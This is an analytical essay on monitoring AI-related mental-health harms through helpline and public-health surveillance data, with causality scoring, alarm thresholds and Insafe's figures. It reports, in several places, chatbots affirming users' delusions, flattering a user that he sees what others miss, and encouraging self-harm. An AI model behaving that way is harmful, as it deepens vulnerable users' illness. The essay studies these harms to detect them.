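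However, psychiatrists already consider which stresses may have triggered an episode, and heavy chatbot use could be one of them. Some cases fit existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* also treats it as a familiar illness in a modern form, but accepts that a chatbot can affirm a delusion more easily than older media could.

The label also implies a cause that nobody has established. After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of patients, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that people now apply the term whenever AI is involved, which obscures the cases in which a chatbot did trigger psychosis. Labels can also change how people understand themselves. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that someone might come to interpret their experiences as AI psychosis after reading about it online or discussing it with a chatbot.

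Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" (UCSF, 2026). This term avoids the objection about cause because it means only that AI use and psychosis occurred together. It still leaves out mania, emotional dependence, and eating disorders that worsen when a chatbot agrees with a user's distorted view of their weight.

*Digital Adverse Events* uses a much broader term, which it defines as unintended negative outcomes in thought, emotion, behaviour, relationships or mental health that are linked in time to the use of a digital system. As with adverse events reported for medicines, the definition does not require proof of cause.

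That definition is probably the better starting point for surveillance, but it is so broad that a rise in delusions could go unnoticed among reports of lost sleep and quarrels about screen time. A service would still have to count delusions separately. The definition also fits the second family of harm badly because it covers only unintended outcomes, and the boys who made the fake picture may well have meant to hurt the girl.

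### Judging cause in one case

Drug safety assessors have standard ways of judging whether a product caused a particular person's reaction. In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published ten questions for this, each scored from −1 to +2. According to LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs that damage the liver, a total of 9 or more makes the link "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

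Imagine Daniel, a delivery driver, rings a crisis line at two in the morning. For six weeks he has been asking a chatbot about patterns in parcel numbers, at first for twenty minutes after work and now for most of the night. He is sure the numbers are messages to him, and the chatbot has told him he sees what others miss. He says he never thought about the numbers before he started using it. He sleeps about four hours a night and has not stopped using the chatbot.

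| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Daniel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | No, published cases leave cause open | 0 |
| 2. Began after exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes, by his own account | +2 |
| 3. Improved on stopping? | +1 / 0 | He has not stopped | 0 |
| 4. Returned on resuming? | +2 / −1 | He has not stopped | 0 |
| 5. Other possible causes? | −1 / +2 | Nobody has investigated | 0 |
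| 6. Returned on placebo? | −1 / +1 | Applies only to trials | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
| 8. Worse with a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | Yes, as sessions grew longer | +1 |
| 9. Similar reaction before? | +1 / 0 | Nobody has asked | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence? | +1 / 0 | Nobody has examined him or the chat log | 0 |

Daniel scores 3, or "possible". Seven of the ten questions add no points because nobody knows the answer or the question doesn't apply. If this is his first episode, he cannot score above 4 until he stops using the chatbot or someone examines him, however much harm the chatbot has done.

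The points he does get are uncertain. Longer sessions may have made him worse, or he may have talked for longer because he was getting worse. If his sister then says that he was copying out parcel numbers before he ever opened the app, Question 2 would subtract a point instead of adding two, and his total would fall to 0, or "doubtful". But the chatbot could have turned an odd hobby into a delusion. Bergson and colleagues classed 18 of their 28 patients as amplifier cases, so an assessor would do better to treat the worsening as the event and ask when it began.

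Other explanations are just as hard to judge. Lack of sleep alone might explain Daniel's state, which would take a point off his score on question 5. But if the chatbot keeps him awake, the lost sleep is part of how it harms him. Question 5 can also decide the result when the suspected cause is a medicine. In *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, the reaction scored 4 because doctors could not rule out the patient's other drugs. Ruling those out would have raised the score to 7, or "probable".

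If symptoms ease when someone stops using a chatbot and return when they resume, that should be stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed, but *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. During a sleepless night using ChatGPT, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors had her chat logs, and Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea arose only that night. She recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and fell ill again three months later.

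Other changes could also explain why her delusions improved after she stopped using ChatGPT and recurred after she resumed. In hospital, she had started an antipsychotic and stopped a prescribed stimulant. Before the relapse, her psychiatrist had reversed both changes, and she had lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had also moved to a newer model, which she found harder to manipulate, and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. LiverTox's rules give no points for an ambiguous recurrence.

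The other common method, the WHO-UMC system, comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala. An assessor weighs the whole case rather than adding up points, and chooses "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", "conditional" (more information is expected) or "unassessable". Daniel's case might be "conditional" if he agreed to a follow-up call, and "unassessable" if he hung up without leaving a name.

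Experts often disagree when they use these methods. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had pairs of experienced assessors judge 48 hospital cases. The pairs agreed on the category in 34 cases with the WHO-UMC system, but in only 22 with a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The choice of method also affects the rating. In *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions*, one committee judged the same 18 reports on both scales. It rated 12 of them "unlikely" on the WHO scale, but on Naranjo's it rated 12 "possible" and only six "doubtful".

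If pharmacologists can't agree on the cause even with a hospital file, a counsellor shouldn't have to judge it during a crisis call. The counsellor's job is to note the few facts someone else would need to judge it later.

### The shortest useful record

For psychiatrists, *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes a "technological history" of which systems a patient uses, how long and how late at night they use them, how attached they are to the chatbot, whether it has influenced their decisions, and what happens when they stop. That suits an hour-long assessment but not a crisis call. Child Helpline International proposes a shorter check, in which counsellors ask "Have you talked to an AI about this?" where their helpline's protocols allow. If the child says yes, they note the platform, the conversation in the child's own words, and whether the AI gave harmful instructions or behaved harmfully.

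A crisis line could manage with five fields, which a counsellor could mostly fill in after the call.

| Field | What to record | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name or type | The chatbot's name |
| Role of AI | Conversation partner, abuser's tool, bad adviser or theme; confirmed or suspected | Conversation partner, confirmed |
| Duration | Rough start date, and whether the problem came before or after | Six weeks; problem came after |
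| Outcome | Main harm and its severity | Delusion, losing sleep |
| How AI came up | Caller raised it, worker asked, or a relative mentioned it | Caller raised it |

The product and the date of the call could help identify the version. The duration field covers time order, which was worth three points in Daniel's case. The last field helps prevent false alarms by letting an analyst separate the cases that callers raised themselves. If a helpline tells its staff in March to start asking about AI, its count will jump that month even if harms have not increased.

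Every field also needs a "not known" option. Without one, a caller who wasn't asked about AI looks the same as a caller who doesn't use it. Referrals and chatbot-written messages can go in a separate tick box, outside the count. The record leaves out transcripts, other possible causes and attempts to stop, which a clinician could ask about later if the caller agreed. Even five fields may be too many on a busy night, so a helpline should test them on real calls first.

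Published schemes for classifying AI incidents require more information than the five fields record. *Digital Adverse Events* sorts cases by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. The five fields cover symptom type, severity and some of the information on mechanism and system features. They don't cover vulnerability, which a counsellor often can't establish.

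Mengesha and colleagues define what to count by specifying the subjects, how they were exposed, the harmful event and the period. The short record and the date of the call supply all of this, but no helpline knows how many people were exposed. Their scheme also keeps partial matches, so a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would also return adults and people who survived. Helplines should likewise keep incomplete records as partial matches, such as a report of a fake nude made with an unknown app. If most records match only partly, the definition may be too narrow.

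Helplines have an advantage over incident databases because they count a consistent unit, the contact. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 full matches for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a company's figures for all its users. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm.

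A different problem with news reports is that several outlets may cover the same event. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon coded 71 articles for dozens of details, including the platform, the length of use, the outcome and how strongly the article blamed the chatbot. They also gave each case an identifier, and found that the 71 articles covered 36 cases. An anonymous crisis line can't match contacts in this way, so it counts someone who rings again and speaks to a different person as a second contact.

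## What call data have detected in public health

Public health agencies already monitor several kinds of calls for help, mostly about poisonings and infections. They have to distinguish a real change from an ordinary busy week, as would a network of helplines monitoring AI-related harms.

### Poison centres

Americans who swallow, inhale or spill something dangerous can ring a poison centre for advice. The country's 55 centres dealt with nearly 2.1 million human exposures in 2024 (National Capital Poison Center, *National poison center statistics, 2024*). The centres upload their records to a shared database every eight minutes (CDC, *NPDS Diagram*). Scientists from CDC and the centres' national association check the database every day for anomalies, such as a jump in calls or in reports of one symptom. If they find one, they may notify the state health department and help it investigate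 (CDC, *National Chemical and Radiological Surveillance Program*).

Analysts can set an alert for the number of calls, or for calls that report a particular product together with particular symptoms. The database's product list has more than 400,000 entries, according to the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*. Helplines would need a similar list of chatbots and apps, and someone to update it.

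In 2015 the centres detected a surge in harm from synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that sellers spray onto plant material and market under names such as spice and K2. *Increase in Reported Adverse Health Effects Related to Synthetic Cannabinoid Use* (Law, Schier and colleagues, 2015) reported that monthly calls rose from 349 in January to 1,501 in April. CDC heard about the increase on 6 April, when most of that month's calls were still to come. Manufacturers often change the formula to avoid detection and regulation, so an alert on a single compound might have missed the surge. Companies also change chatbots often, which is a good reason to count calls about companion chatbots as a group as well as by product.

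Three years later, Connecticut officials learned of an outbreak linked to the same class of drugs when the media reported that several people had been found unresponsive in a city park. *Notes from the Field* (Jones, Soto and colleagues, 2020) describes how the state health department then used emergency department records to judge the outbreak's size. When people collapse together in a public place, bystanders will probably notice before analysts do. Chatbot users are more likely to come to harm at home, in different cities, so pooled records could do more to reveal these harms.

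### Calls to NHS 111

In England, people with an urgent health problem can ring NHS 111 for advice. A government team analyses these calls every working day, along with online assessments, ambulance calls, GP consultations and emergency department visits. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's data cover more than 200,000 patient encounters a day and over 140 indicators, each a count of one type of complaint, such as cough or diarrhoea. The work began in the late 1990s with one epidemiologist, one region and one indicator, "cold or flu", and the phone service faxed its figures once a week. A few helplines could start tracking AI-related harms on a similarly small scale.

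Calls can rise before other records do. *Tracking the spatial diffusion of influenza and norovirus using telehealth data* (Cooper, Smith and colleagues, 2008) examined calls to NHS Direct, the forerunner of NHS 111, about schoolchildren with fever. Software detected a cluster around Wigan in late November 2005, with 34 calls in a week when about 15 were expected. Flu-like illness diagnosed by GPs in northern England peaked three weeks later. This gap overstates the lead because it compares the start of one rise with the peak of another. The researchers also ran the analysis after the outbreak was over.

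Other phone lines have given at most two weeks' warning. In Ontario, calls about vomiting ran two weeks ahead of laboratory results for norovirus, according to *Monitoring telehealth vomiting calls as a potential public health early warning system*. *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance* found that calls to a Swedish nurse line ran two weeks ahead of flu diagnoses in the winter of 2008–09, had no lead in the 2009 pandemic, and ran one week ahead in each of the next two outbreaks. In 2007–08 the calls did not track the diagnoses at all. The lack of a lead in the pandemic is discouraging, because a new strain was spreading and early warning would have been most useful then, but one outbreak doesn't prove much.

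Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, tested what England's syndromic surveillance system could miss by adding simulated outbreaks to ordinary daily counts and running the usual detection software. The software detected every simulated flu pandemic in NHS 111 call data, but it typically took 58 days to detect the fastest-spreading ones, by which time about 84,000 people would have had symptoms. With GP consultation data, it detected them after 47 days and about 14,000 cases.

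Call data were much worse at detecting a stomach infection spread by one area's water supply. The chance of detecting an outbreak reached 50% only when it made between 1,000 and 3,800 people ill, depending on the area, and detection took 16 to 18 days. The researchers estimated that 0.8% of those who fell ill would ring NHS 111 and that call handlers would record three quarters of these calls as diarrhoea. At those rates, 1,000 sick people would produce six calls recorded as diarrhoea. The invented companion-app case, in which 20 of the 1,000 people harmed reached the analyst, may have been optimistic.

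Call data can also provide reassurance. After an oil depot exploded north of London in 2005 and sent smoke over much of south-east England, calls and GP consultations gave officials evidence that the smoke had not harmed public health. Helpline calls might provide similar evidence after a major chatbot update. But if only six in every 1,000 people harmed appear in the records, a lack of calls can rule out a large problem but not a small one.

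### How analysts decide that a count is unusual

Suppose a helpline receives an average of two calls a week about some topic, such as fake nudes. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will bring no calls and others five. If the calls are independent of one another and the average stays constant, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k calls in a week is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

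where λ is the average. With an average of 2, six or more calls arrive by chance in 1.7% of weeks, and seven or more in 0.45%. An alarm set at six would therefore go off by mistake about once every 14 months, which is easy to live with. However, if the helpline watches 50 such topics, it should expect 0.83 false alarms a week, or about 43 a year.

| Calls needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a week, one topic | False alarms per week, 50 topics | Chance of an alarm in a week if calls double |
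|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 0.83 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.45% | 0.23 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from six to seven cuts false alarms to about one a month, but the helpline takes longer to notice real changes. If calls about fake nudes double to four a week, an alarm set at six takes nearly five weeks on average to go off, and one set at seven takes nine.

Waiting for a repeat can also reduce false alarms. In their simulations, Colón-González and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected only after alarms on three consecutive days. If the helpline waited for two consecutive weeks with six or more calls on the same topic, it would get a false alarm only about once every 73 weeks across all 50 topics. But it would take six months, on average, to notice that calls about a topic had doubled.

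Pooling records works much better. Ten helplines that each receive two calls a week receive 20 together. By chance, the total reaches 31 or more in 1.3% of weeks, but if calls double at all ten, it does so in about 94% of weeks. With a threshold of 31, the network would probably notice the increase in the first week and have slightly fewer false alarms than a single helpline with a threshold of six. This works only if all ten record the topic in the same way.

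The number of calls varies more than the Poisson model predicts, partly because one person may ring several times. The English software adjusts for this extra variation, and for weekends, public holidays and the time of year. Like the Poisson threshold, it compares the number of calls about a complaint with past numbers for the same complaint, whereas the ratios used for medicines compare products with one another.

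Someone still has to judge the alarms. England's system produces more than 50 a day, and about ten people run the service, according to *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Colón-González and colleagues report that around 0.8% of alarms lead to public health action. At that rate, 50 alarms a day would lead to about two actions in a working week.

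### Helplines during COVID-19

Crisis lines resemble the services that would hear about AI-related harms more closely than NHS 111 does, but they seldom pool their records. Brülhart, Klotzbücher and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls*, pooled data on 8 million calls to 23 helplines in 19 countries and territories. Call volumes first rose clearly in the third week after a local outbreak began, to 13.5% above normal, and peaked at 35% above normal in the sixth week. Some helplines could not answer every call, so demand probably rose more than these figures show.

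Daily records could therefore have revealed the rise in distress within about three weeks, but nobody was pooling them at the time. The researchers had to approach 154 helplines, of which 37 sent data and 23 had data detailed and consistent enough to use. Early results from individual helplines appeared in the spring of 2020, but the full study did not come out until November 2021. Members of an early-warning network have to agree on categories and data sharing in advance.

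The study also shows how a topic's share of calls can mislead. Before the pandemic, 37% of calls were about relationships, and in the first wave that share fell by 2.5 percentage points. But if total calls rise by 35% while the share falls by that much, the number of calls about relationships still rises by about a quarter. A helpline that tracked only the share would have thought the problem was easing. Averages also hid some changes. The share of calls about violence fell slightly overall but rose by 0.9 percentage points among women under 30.

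Data from a single helpline might not have shown the crisis. During the first wave of COVID-19, calls to the main American suicide line stayed at their 2019 level of about 32,000 a week, while calls to a disaster helpline advertised to people affected by the pandemic rose from about 500 a week to about 3,000.

First-time or occasional callers made between 49% and 81% of calls, depending on the helpline, so regular callers may have made up to about half of a helpline's calls. One person who rings every night could alone trigger an alarm set at six calls.

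The share of calls about fear rose the most, by 2.4 percentage points. Because the helplines used different forms, the researchers had sorted calls into eight broad topics, and "fear" included both anxiety disorders and fear of infection. If they hadn't known there was a pandemic, they could have concluded from these figures only that more callers were frightened.

### Harms that have no category yet

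The methods described so far all depend on having a category to count. In 2022 doctors in Britain began to see young children with acute hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, of unknown cause, and the health agency identified the first cases in March and April. On 6 April its surveillance team created a new indicator, "liver conditions", from diagnoses that emergency departments were already recording. *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports 31 visits by children aged one to four at 83 departments between April and July, compared with between five and nine in the same months of each of the previous four years.

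When the team looked back, the rise was visible from early January. The data had been arriving every day, but nobody had grouped or monitored those diagnoses, so the system gave no early warning. The team is now exploring software that would detect unusual groups of diagnoses without anyone specifying them in advance.

Most new AI harms require this second kind of detection, in which someone notices a problem that has no category. Some, such as fake nudes and delusions involving chatbots, are familiar enough for a helpline to add them to its form and apply a threshold to the counts. But no threshold would have caught the cases in the invented example of the chatbot that claimed to suffer, because the three services filed them under three different broad categories, where a few extra calls would hardly change the totals.

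Free text makes it possible to find such cases later. The hepatitis team could reconstruct four years of normal counts because doctors had recorded specific diagnoses, though nobody was counting them. A helpline that records only a ticked box can't reconstruct its counts this way. If the worker also writes "afraid the chatbot is in pain when she logs off", someone can search the old notes when a second case turns up and work out when the problem began.

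A worker also has to recognise that something is odd and tell somebody. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* reports that when Westchester County in New York State tracked eight types of complaint in emergency departments, several unusual events over nine months came to light because staff telephoned. Frontline staff do no extra work for the English system, which keeps it cheap, but a system for new AI harms would probably need them to make such calls.

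Britain has a group for sharing this kind of observation about suicide. Samaritans shares information from its online safety work with the health department's Concerning Methods Working Group, among others, according to the charity's *AI Chatbots* (2026). Slides published by the Local Government Association describe what was probably the same group under an earlier name. That group included government departments and bodies such as the police, and met after someone identified an emerging method rather than on a fixed timetable.

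Statistics on suicide methods arrive much more slowly. England's police forces now send the government data on suspected suicides, by age group, gender and method, within three months of a death. Official figures could take up to two years, according to the UK government's *National system launched to rapidly identify trends in suicides* (2023). The government also planned to let anyone who came across a dangerous new method report it directly, and to send alerts to schools and charities. One worker's observation could then reach officials before there were enough deaths to show up in the statistics.

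Samaritans gives no examples of what the working group has detected and does not say how quickly it detected anything. Keeping such details private is reasonable because publicity could spread a method, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the group works. A similar group for AI would face the same difficulty with nudifying apps, since a public warning that named one could bring it customers. Children's helplines in Europe hold their own early-warning meetings through a network called Insafe.

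Drug monitoring networks have an advantage over these groups because a laboratory can identify a substance that nobody has reported before. The European Union Drugs Agency runs an early warning system for new psychoactive substances, and the United Nations recorded 755 such substances in 2024. *Complementary insights from wastewater surveillance and the toxicology findings of clinical presentations* points out that surveys can miss new drugs because users often don't know what they have taken. *The public health risks of counterfeit pills* recommends that warning systems combine police seizures, drug-checking services, emergency records and tests after fatal overdoses. For AI harms, the closest equivalent to a laboratory sample is a chat log or a fake picture, and helplines often don't have either.

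Quick detection and response may not be enough. Türkiye's early warning group banned 125 new compounds between 2011 and 2014, but manufacturers kept producing new variants. In 2023 and 2024, synthetic cannabinoids were involved in half of the country's drug deaths, according to *Drug-Induced Deaths in Türkiye, 2010–2024*. Banning nudifying apps one at a time could fail similarly if developers keep releasing new ones.

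Relying on workers' judgement can also produce false alarms, because workers choose which topic to flag after hearing the calls. Suppose a helpline receives a call about suffering chatbots once every two years on average. Under the Poisson model, two such calls would arrive in the same week about once in 420 years. This figure makes the pair seem stronger evidence than it is, because the calls could have shared any of thousands of other strange details, and in a busy service some such matches will occur by chance.

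Helplines can check whether two matching calls are a coincidence by writing a case definition as soon as someone notices the match, sending it to other services, and counting only the calls that arrive afterwards. Few more will come if the match was a coincidence, but if other services start to report the same thing, the helplines have a category to count and can apply the thresholds to it.

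## The European network of children's helplines

Children's helplines in Europe already count contacts in shared categories and meet regularly to compare whatever seems new. They do this through Insafe, a network of national Safer Internet Centres. A centre usually combines a helpline for children, parents and teachers; a hotline where the public can report illegal material; and an awareness programme for schools and families. Insafe is probably the nearest thing to a working sentinel system for AI-related harms, although it wasn't designed for that.

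Every three months, each helpline reports how many contacts it received on each topic, how people got in touch, who they were and, where possible, which platform the problem arose on. It can also comment on cases and trends. The *BIK Helpline Observatory* (2026), a report from Better Internet for Kids, the European Commission's platform for child safety online, contains the figures for January to March 2026.

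Helplines also hold an online early-warning meeting about every six weeks to describe what they are seeing in their own countries. Better Internet for Kids' *Helpline early warning meetings 2026-2027* (2026) invites them to raise concerns about particular apps, difficulties in getting content removed, media coverage and new research. A chat channel stays open between meetings.

The meetings can give a much earlier warning than the counts. For April to June 2026, helplines had until 10 July to send in their figures, and the report was due in August. A problem that began in early April would therefore take about four months to appear in the counts, but someone could raise it at a meeting within six weeks.

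### Twenty categories and none for AI

In the first quarter of 2026, 27 helplines in 26 countries logged 17,103 contacts. About 64% came from children and teenagers, 29% from parents, and the rest from teachers and social workers. Cyberbullying was the most common subject, at 12.75%. Sexual coercion and extortion was second, at 10.45%. In these cases, often called sextortion, someone threatens to publish sexual pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Requests for information about the internet made up 9.29%, potentially harmful content 8.21%, and e-crime such as phishing and identity theft 8.04%.

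Insafe's figures cover only contacts about life online. Its helplines received just over 57,000 such contacts in 2025, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025*. European child helplines receive around a million counselling contacts a year on all subjects, according to Child Helpline International's *A Secure Future for Safer Internet Centres Must Be A Core Element* (2026). The two totals don't cover exactly the same helplines, but the gap is large. If a girl rings about loneliness and mentions in passing that she talks mostly to a chatbot, her call may not be counted in Insafe's figures.

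The quarterly report describes several AI-related harms. Nudifying apps featured in a growing number of extortion cases. The Dutch helpline had also seen blackmailers use AI to make non-nude pictures of young people doing things they had not done. Some callers said they were in love with a chatbot, and one had an AI companion that told them what to make for lunch and which clothes to wear. AI also seemed to be making scams and phishing more sophisticated.

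The report does not quantify any of these remarks. Helplines sort contacts into 20 categories, none of which is for AI. They last updated the categories in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The report also sorts harms by where they occurred, but its list of messaging services, social media, video games, websites and virtual reality has no obvious place for a companion app.

The definitions suggest roughly where AI-related contacts end up.

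| What the caller describes | Likely category | All contacts in that category, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail with a fake nude | Sexual coercion and extortion | About 1,790 |
| A fake nude passed round a class | Non-consensual sharing of intimate images | About 1,140 |
| Being in love with a chatbot | Love, relationships and sexuality | About 1,230 |
| Being unable to stop talking to a chatbot | Excessive use | About 880 |
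| A scam that uses a cloned voice | E-crime | About 1,380 |
| Dangerous diet advice from a chatbot | Potentially harmful content | About 1,400 |

Counsellors could reasonably choose different categories in several of these cases. A fake nude of a teacher is even harder to categorise, because the definition of cyberbullying covers children and the one for intimate images covers sharing among peers. The suicide category includes pro-suicide websites and suicidal thoughts resulting from online abuse, but a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to die doesn't clearly fit either description.

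Suppose 30 more teenagers than usual contacted the network in one quarter because they could not stop talking to a companion chatbot, and counsellors recorded them all under excessive use. The category would grow from about 880 contacts to 910. Under the Poisson model, a count typically varies by chance by the square root of its average, which is also about 30 here, so an analyst would have no reason to investigate the increase.

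The number of cases in a category can also stay flat while the problem changes. If blackmailers switch from real pictures to fake ones, the number of extortion cases may not change, but telling children not to send nude pictures would no longer protect them.

The written remarks change over time. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 3 2025* mentions AI only as something children use to write their messages to helplines. The next quarter's summary adds that people were using it to humiliate others and to extort money, and the one after that adds AI companions and scams. These problems may be spreading, but counsellors may also have started to ask about AI, or whoever compiled the remarks may have become more interested in it. If helplines had used a tick box to record cases involving AI since the summer of 2025, there would be three quarterly figures to compare.

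### Checking the arithmetic

According to the report for the first quarter of 2026, contacts about cyberbullying had risen by 75% since the previous quarter. That can't be right if its other figures are. Total contacts rose by 14%, while cyberbullying's share of them fell from 13.96% to 12.75%. The number of cyberbullying contacts should therefore have changed by a factor of

1.14 × (12.75 ÷ 13.96) = 1.04

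This is a rise of about 4%, from roughly 2,090 contacts to 2,180. A 75% rise would have meant about 3,650 contacts, or 21% of the total. The public summary, Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 1 2026* (2026), does not include the claim.

The 75% figure may belong to a different category, potentially harmful content, which rose from 5.37% of contacts to 8.21%. The same calculation gives a rise of 74% for that category. The match could be a coincidence, but a rise in potentially harmful content would matter more than a rise in cyberbullying, because the category includes any issue that the others don't cover. New problems are likely to be counted there. The report mentions cases in which an online network known as the Com coerced victims into self-harm or cruelty, but it doesn't give how many there were. The figures also don't show whether AI contributed to the rise.

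Two smaller discrepancies are harder to explain. The report gives the number of extortion cases as almost 1,600, but 10.45% of 17,103 is nearly 1,790. The 20 shares also add up to only 96%, which leaves about 650 contacts without a category, even though one category should include everything left over. The previous quarter's shares fall short by a similar amount. If counsellors found that these contacts fitted no category, an analyst looking for new harms would most want to read them.

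Readers can find these discrepancies because the report prints its totals and shares, but they cannot run the same checks on the statement that AI features in "increasing numbers" of extortion cases.

### A changing set of helplines

Parents account for the whole 14% rise in contacts. Their share rose by 12 percentage points, to 29%, which means they made about 2,500 more contacts than in the previous quarter. Total contacts rose by only about 2,100. Contacts from everyone else therefore fell slightly, so the rise is not evidence that more children asked for help.

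Contacts about suicide fell even more sharply, from about 760 to 310. The drop is too large to be chance. Probably different helplines sent in figures, or some of them sorted their calls differently, since it seems unlikely that suicidal thoughts linked to life online fell by 60% in one winter. In the last quarter of 2025, 32 helplines in 29 countries contributed, five more than in the first quarter of 2026. Analysts could remove much of this problem by comparing only the helplines that reported in both quarters, but the published figures combine them all.

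Some helplines sent no data because they had no funding at the time, according to Better Internet for Kids. In the latest funding round, centres in 13 EU countries were put on a waiting list instead of receiving EU money. Insafe's weekly update to its members names the countries (Insafe, 2026). Nine of the 13 still appear in the figures for the first quarter, but Austria, Hungary, Latvia and Slovakia do not. A new kind of harm that began in one of those four could have spread for months before it appeared in the figures.

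As a stopgap, each of the 13 centres could claim €14,300. To qualify, a centre had to take part in the early-warning meetings, among other tasks, but sending quarterly figures was not a condition. The payments therefore supported the meetings more than the data collection. A call for new funding applications closed on 1 October 2026. In July, Child Helpline International and its partners had asked for bridge funding, describing the centres as "early-warning systems" for policymakers. They would clearly benefit from the funding, but the gaps in the data support their case.

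Information about products is even less complete. Only 14 helplines, about half of those that contributed, could record the platform where a problem occurred. They identified a particular social network in 3,695 cases, of which 41% involved TikTok. The shares for types of platform varied widely from quarter to quarter. Virtual reality accounted for 12% of cases in the third quarter of 2025 and 1% two quarters later. Over the same three quarters, the share for messaging services fell from 44% to 15% and then rose to 42%, although Insafe (2026) put the middle quarter's share at 35% in an infographic.

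So few helplines record platforms that one busy service could shift the shares considerably by changing how it records them, so the fall in messaging's share that autumn probably doesn't mean that children stopped using it. A new field for chatbots would have the same problem if only half the network filled it in, so it would need the "not known" option that a short record of AI cases requires.

### What came up at the meetings

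At the early-warning meetings, helplines reported details about AI that the 20 categories could not record. Better Internet for Kids' *Helpline early warning meeting 12th March 2026* (2026) has entries from 19 countries. The German helpline had heard from young people who feared they were addicted to AI and wanted help to stop. It also reported emotional attachment to AI characters, which made some young people uneasy. Young people told its counsellors that they talked to AI because they had nobody else, or because they didn't think their problems were important enough for a real person.

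At the same meeting, one of the two Danish organisations present passed on reports from schools of AI-made sexual pictures and videos of teachers. Pupils were also making them of one another. The fakes took no skill to make and were often impossible to tell from real footage. The British helpline also described serious problems with AI-made content for teachers, a group of victims that the obvious categories leave out by definition. The Irish helpline had handled several cases of AI-altered images of children. Helplines in several countries said that chatbots were referring young people to them.

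Better Internet for Kids' *Helplines early warning meeting 22nd April 2026* (2026) records a report from Italy of blackmail with a nudified version of an innocent photograph. The German helpline described extortion that involved a doctored picture and a tactic the helpline had not seen before. The notes don't record whether the blackmailer used AI, and the victim may have had no way to know. Both cases would appear in the quarterly figures only as sexual extortion.

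By June, the French helpline was seeing many cases of deepfakes and fake nudes and found that young people struggled to tell what was real, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Helpline early warning meeting 3rd June 2026* (2026). The British helpline reported nudified images made from children's TikTok videos. Across the three meetings, helplines in Denmark, Ireland, Italy, France and the UK described sexual or otherwise altered images made with AI.

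Some of the best examples of how the meetings work don't involve AI. In June the Croatian helpline described strangers who recorded children on a video-chat site and posted the recordings to humiliate them. The French helpline had seen recordings from a different site turn up on other platforms, and other helplines named similar sites. Counsellors might have filed these cases under cyberbullying, online reputation or grooming, and then nobody reading the totals would have connected them.

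The Belgian helpline also raised the grooming of children through Spotify. Its staff later wrote an explanation of how offenders were doing it, and Better Internet for Kids sent this to the whole network with the meeting notes, *Helpline Early Warning meeting* (2026). A helpline in another country could then recognise the method the first time a child described it. The problem was new to many people at the meeting, although the notes link to a news story about an earlier case.

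Helplines can also identify false alarms by comparing their reports. In April the Belgian and Danish helplines described receiving large numbers of messages with links to supposed child abuse material on Telegram. The Belgian helpline had found that only a few of the links led to such material. The Danish helpline thought that the senders were contacting several organisations at once, and that the volume was slowing Telegram's responses. A helpline that considered only the messages it received might have concluded that abuse material was suddenly much more common in its country.

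### From anecdotes to evidence

The meetings are a good way to establish that a problem exists in more than one country. Reports from five countries are a reasonable basis for saying that AI-made images of children are a European problem. But they are weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be, because the people at the meetings listen to one another and follow much of the same news. Someone who hears a Danish colleague describe fake films of teachers in March is more likely to notice and mention a similar case in April.

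There is much less evidence of attachment to chatbots. The German helpline's account in March is the only detailed one in the three sets of notes, and the April and June notes don't mention AI companions. The problem may have continued, since helplines raise whatever seems most pressing and many were dealing with a surge in extortion. Attendance also varies. The April notes have entries from 15 countries and the June notes from 16, and Ireland, which had reported altered images in March, was absent from both.

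The meetings and the counts cannot show how common harm is among AI users, because helplines hear from only an unknown fraction of those who have a problem. The first-quarter report does cite a survey in which 72% of Europeans aged 9 to 16 used generative AI in some way. If helplines had a tick box for AI, Insafe could calculate the share of its contacts that involve it, though the group of helplines would still change from quarter to quarter.

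Readers also cannot establish cause from the notes of a meeting, because the notes are far removed from the original contacts. A counsellor has summarised a conversation, a colleague has summarised several such accounts, and someone else has reduced that to a few lines. Case definitions and dates of first use get lost along the way, if anyone asked about them at all.

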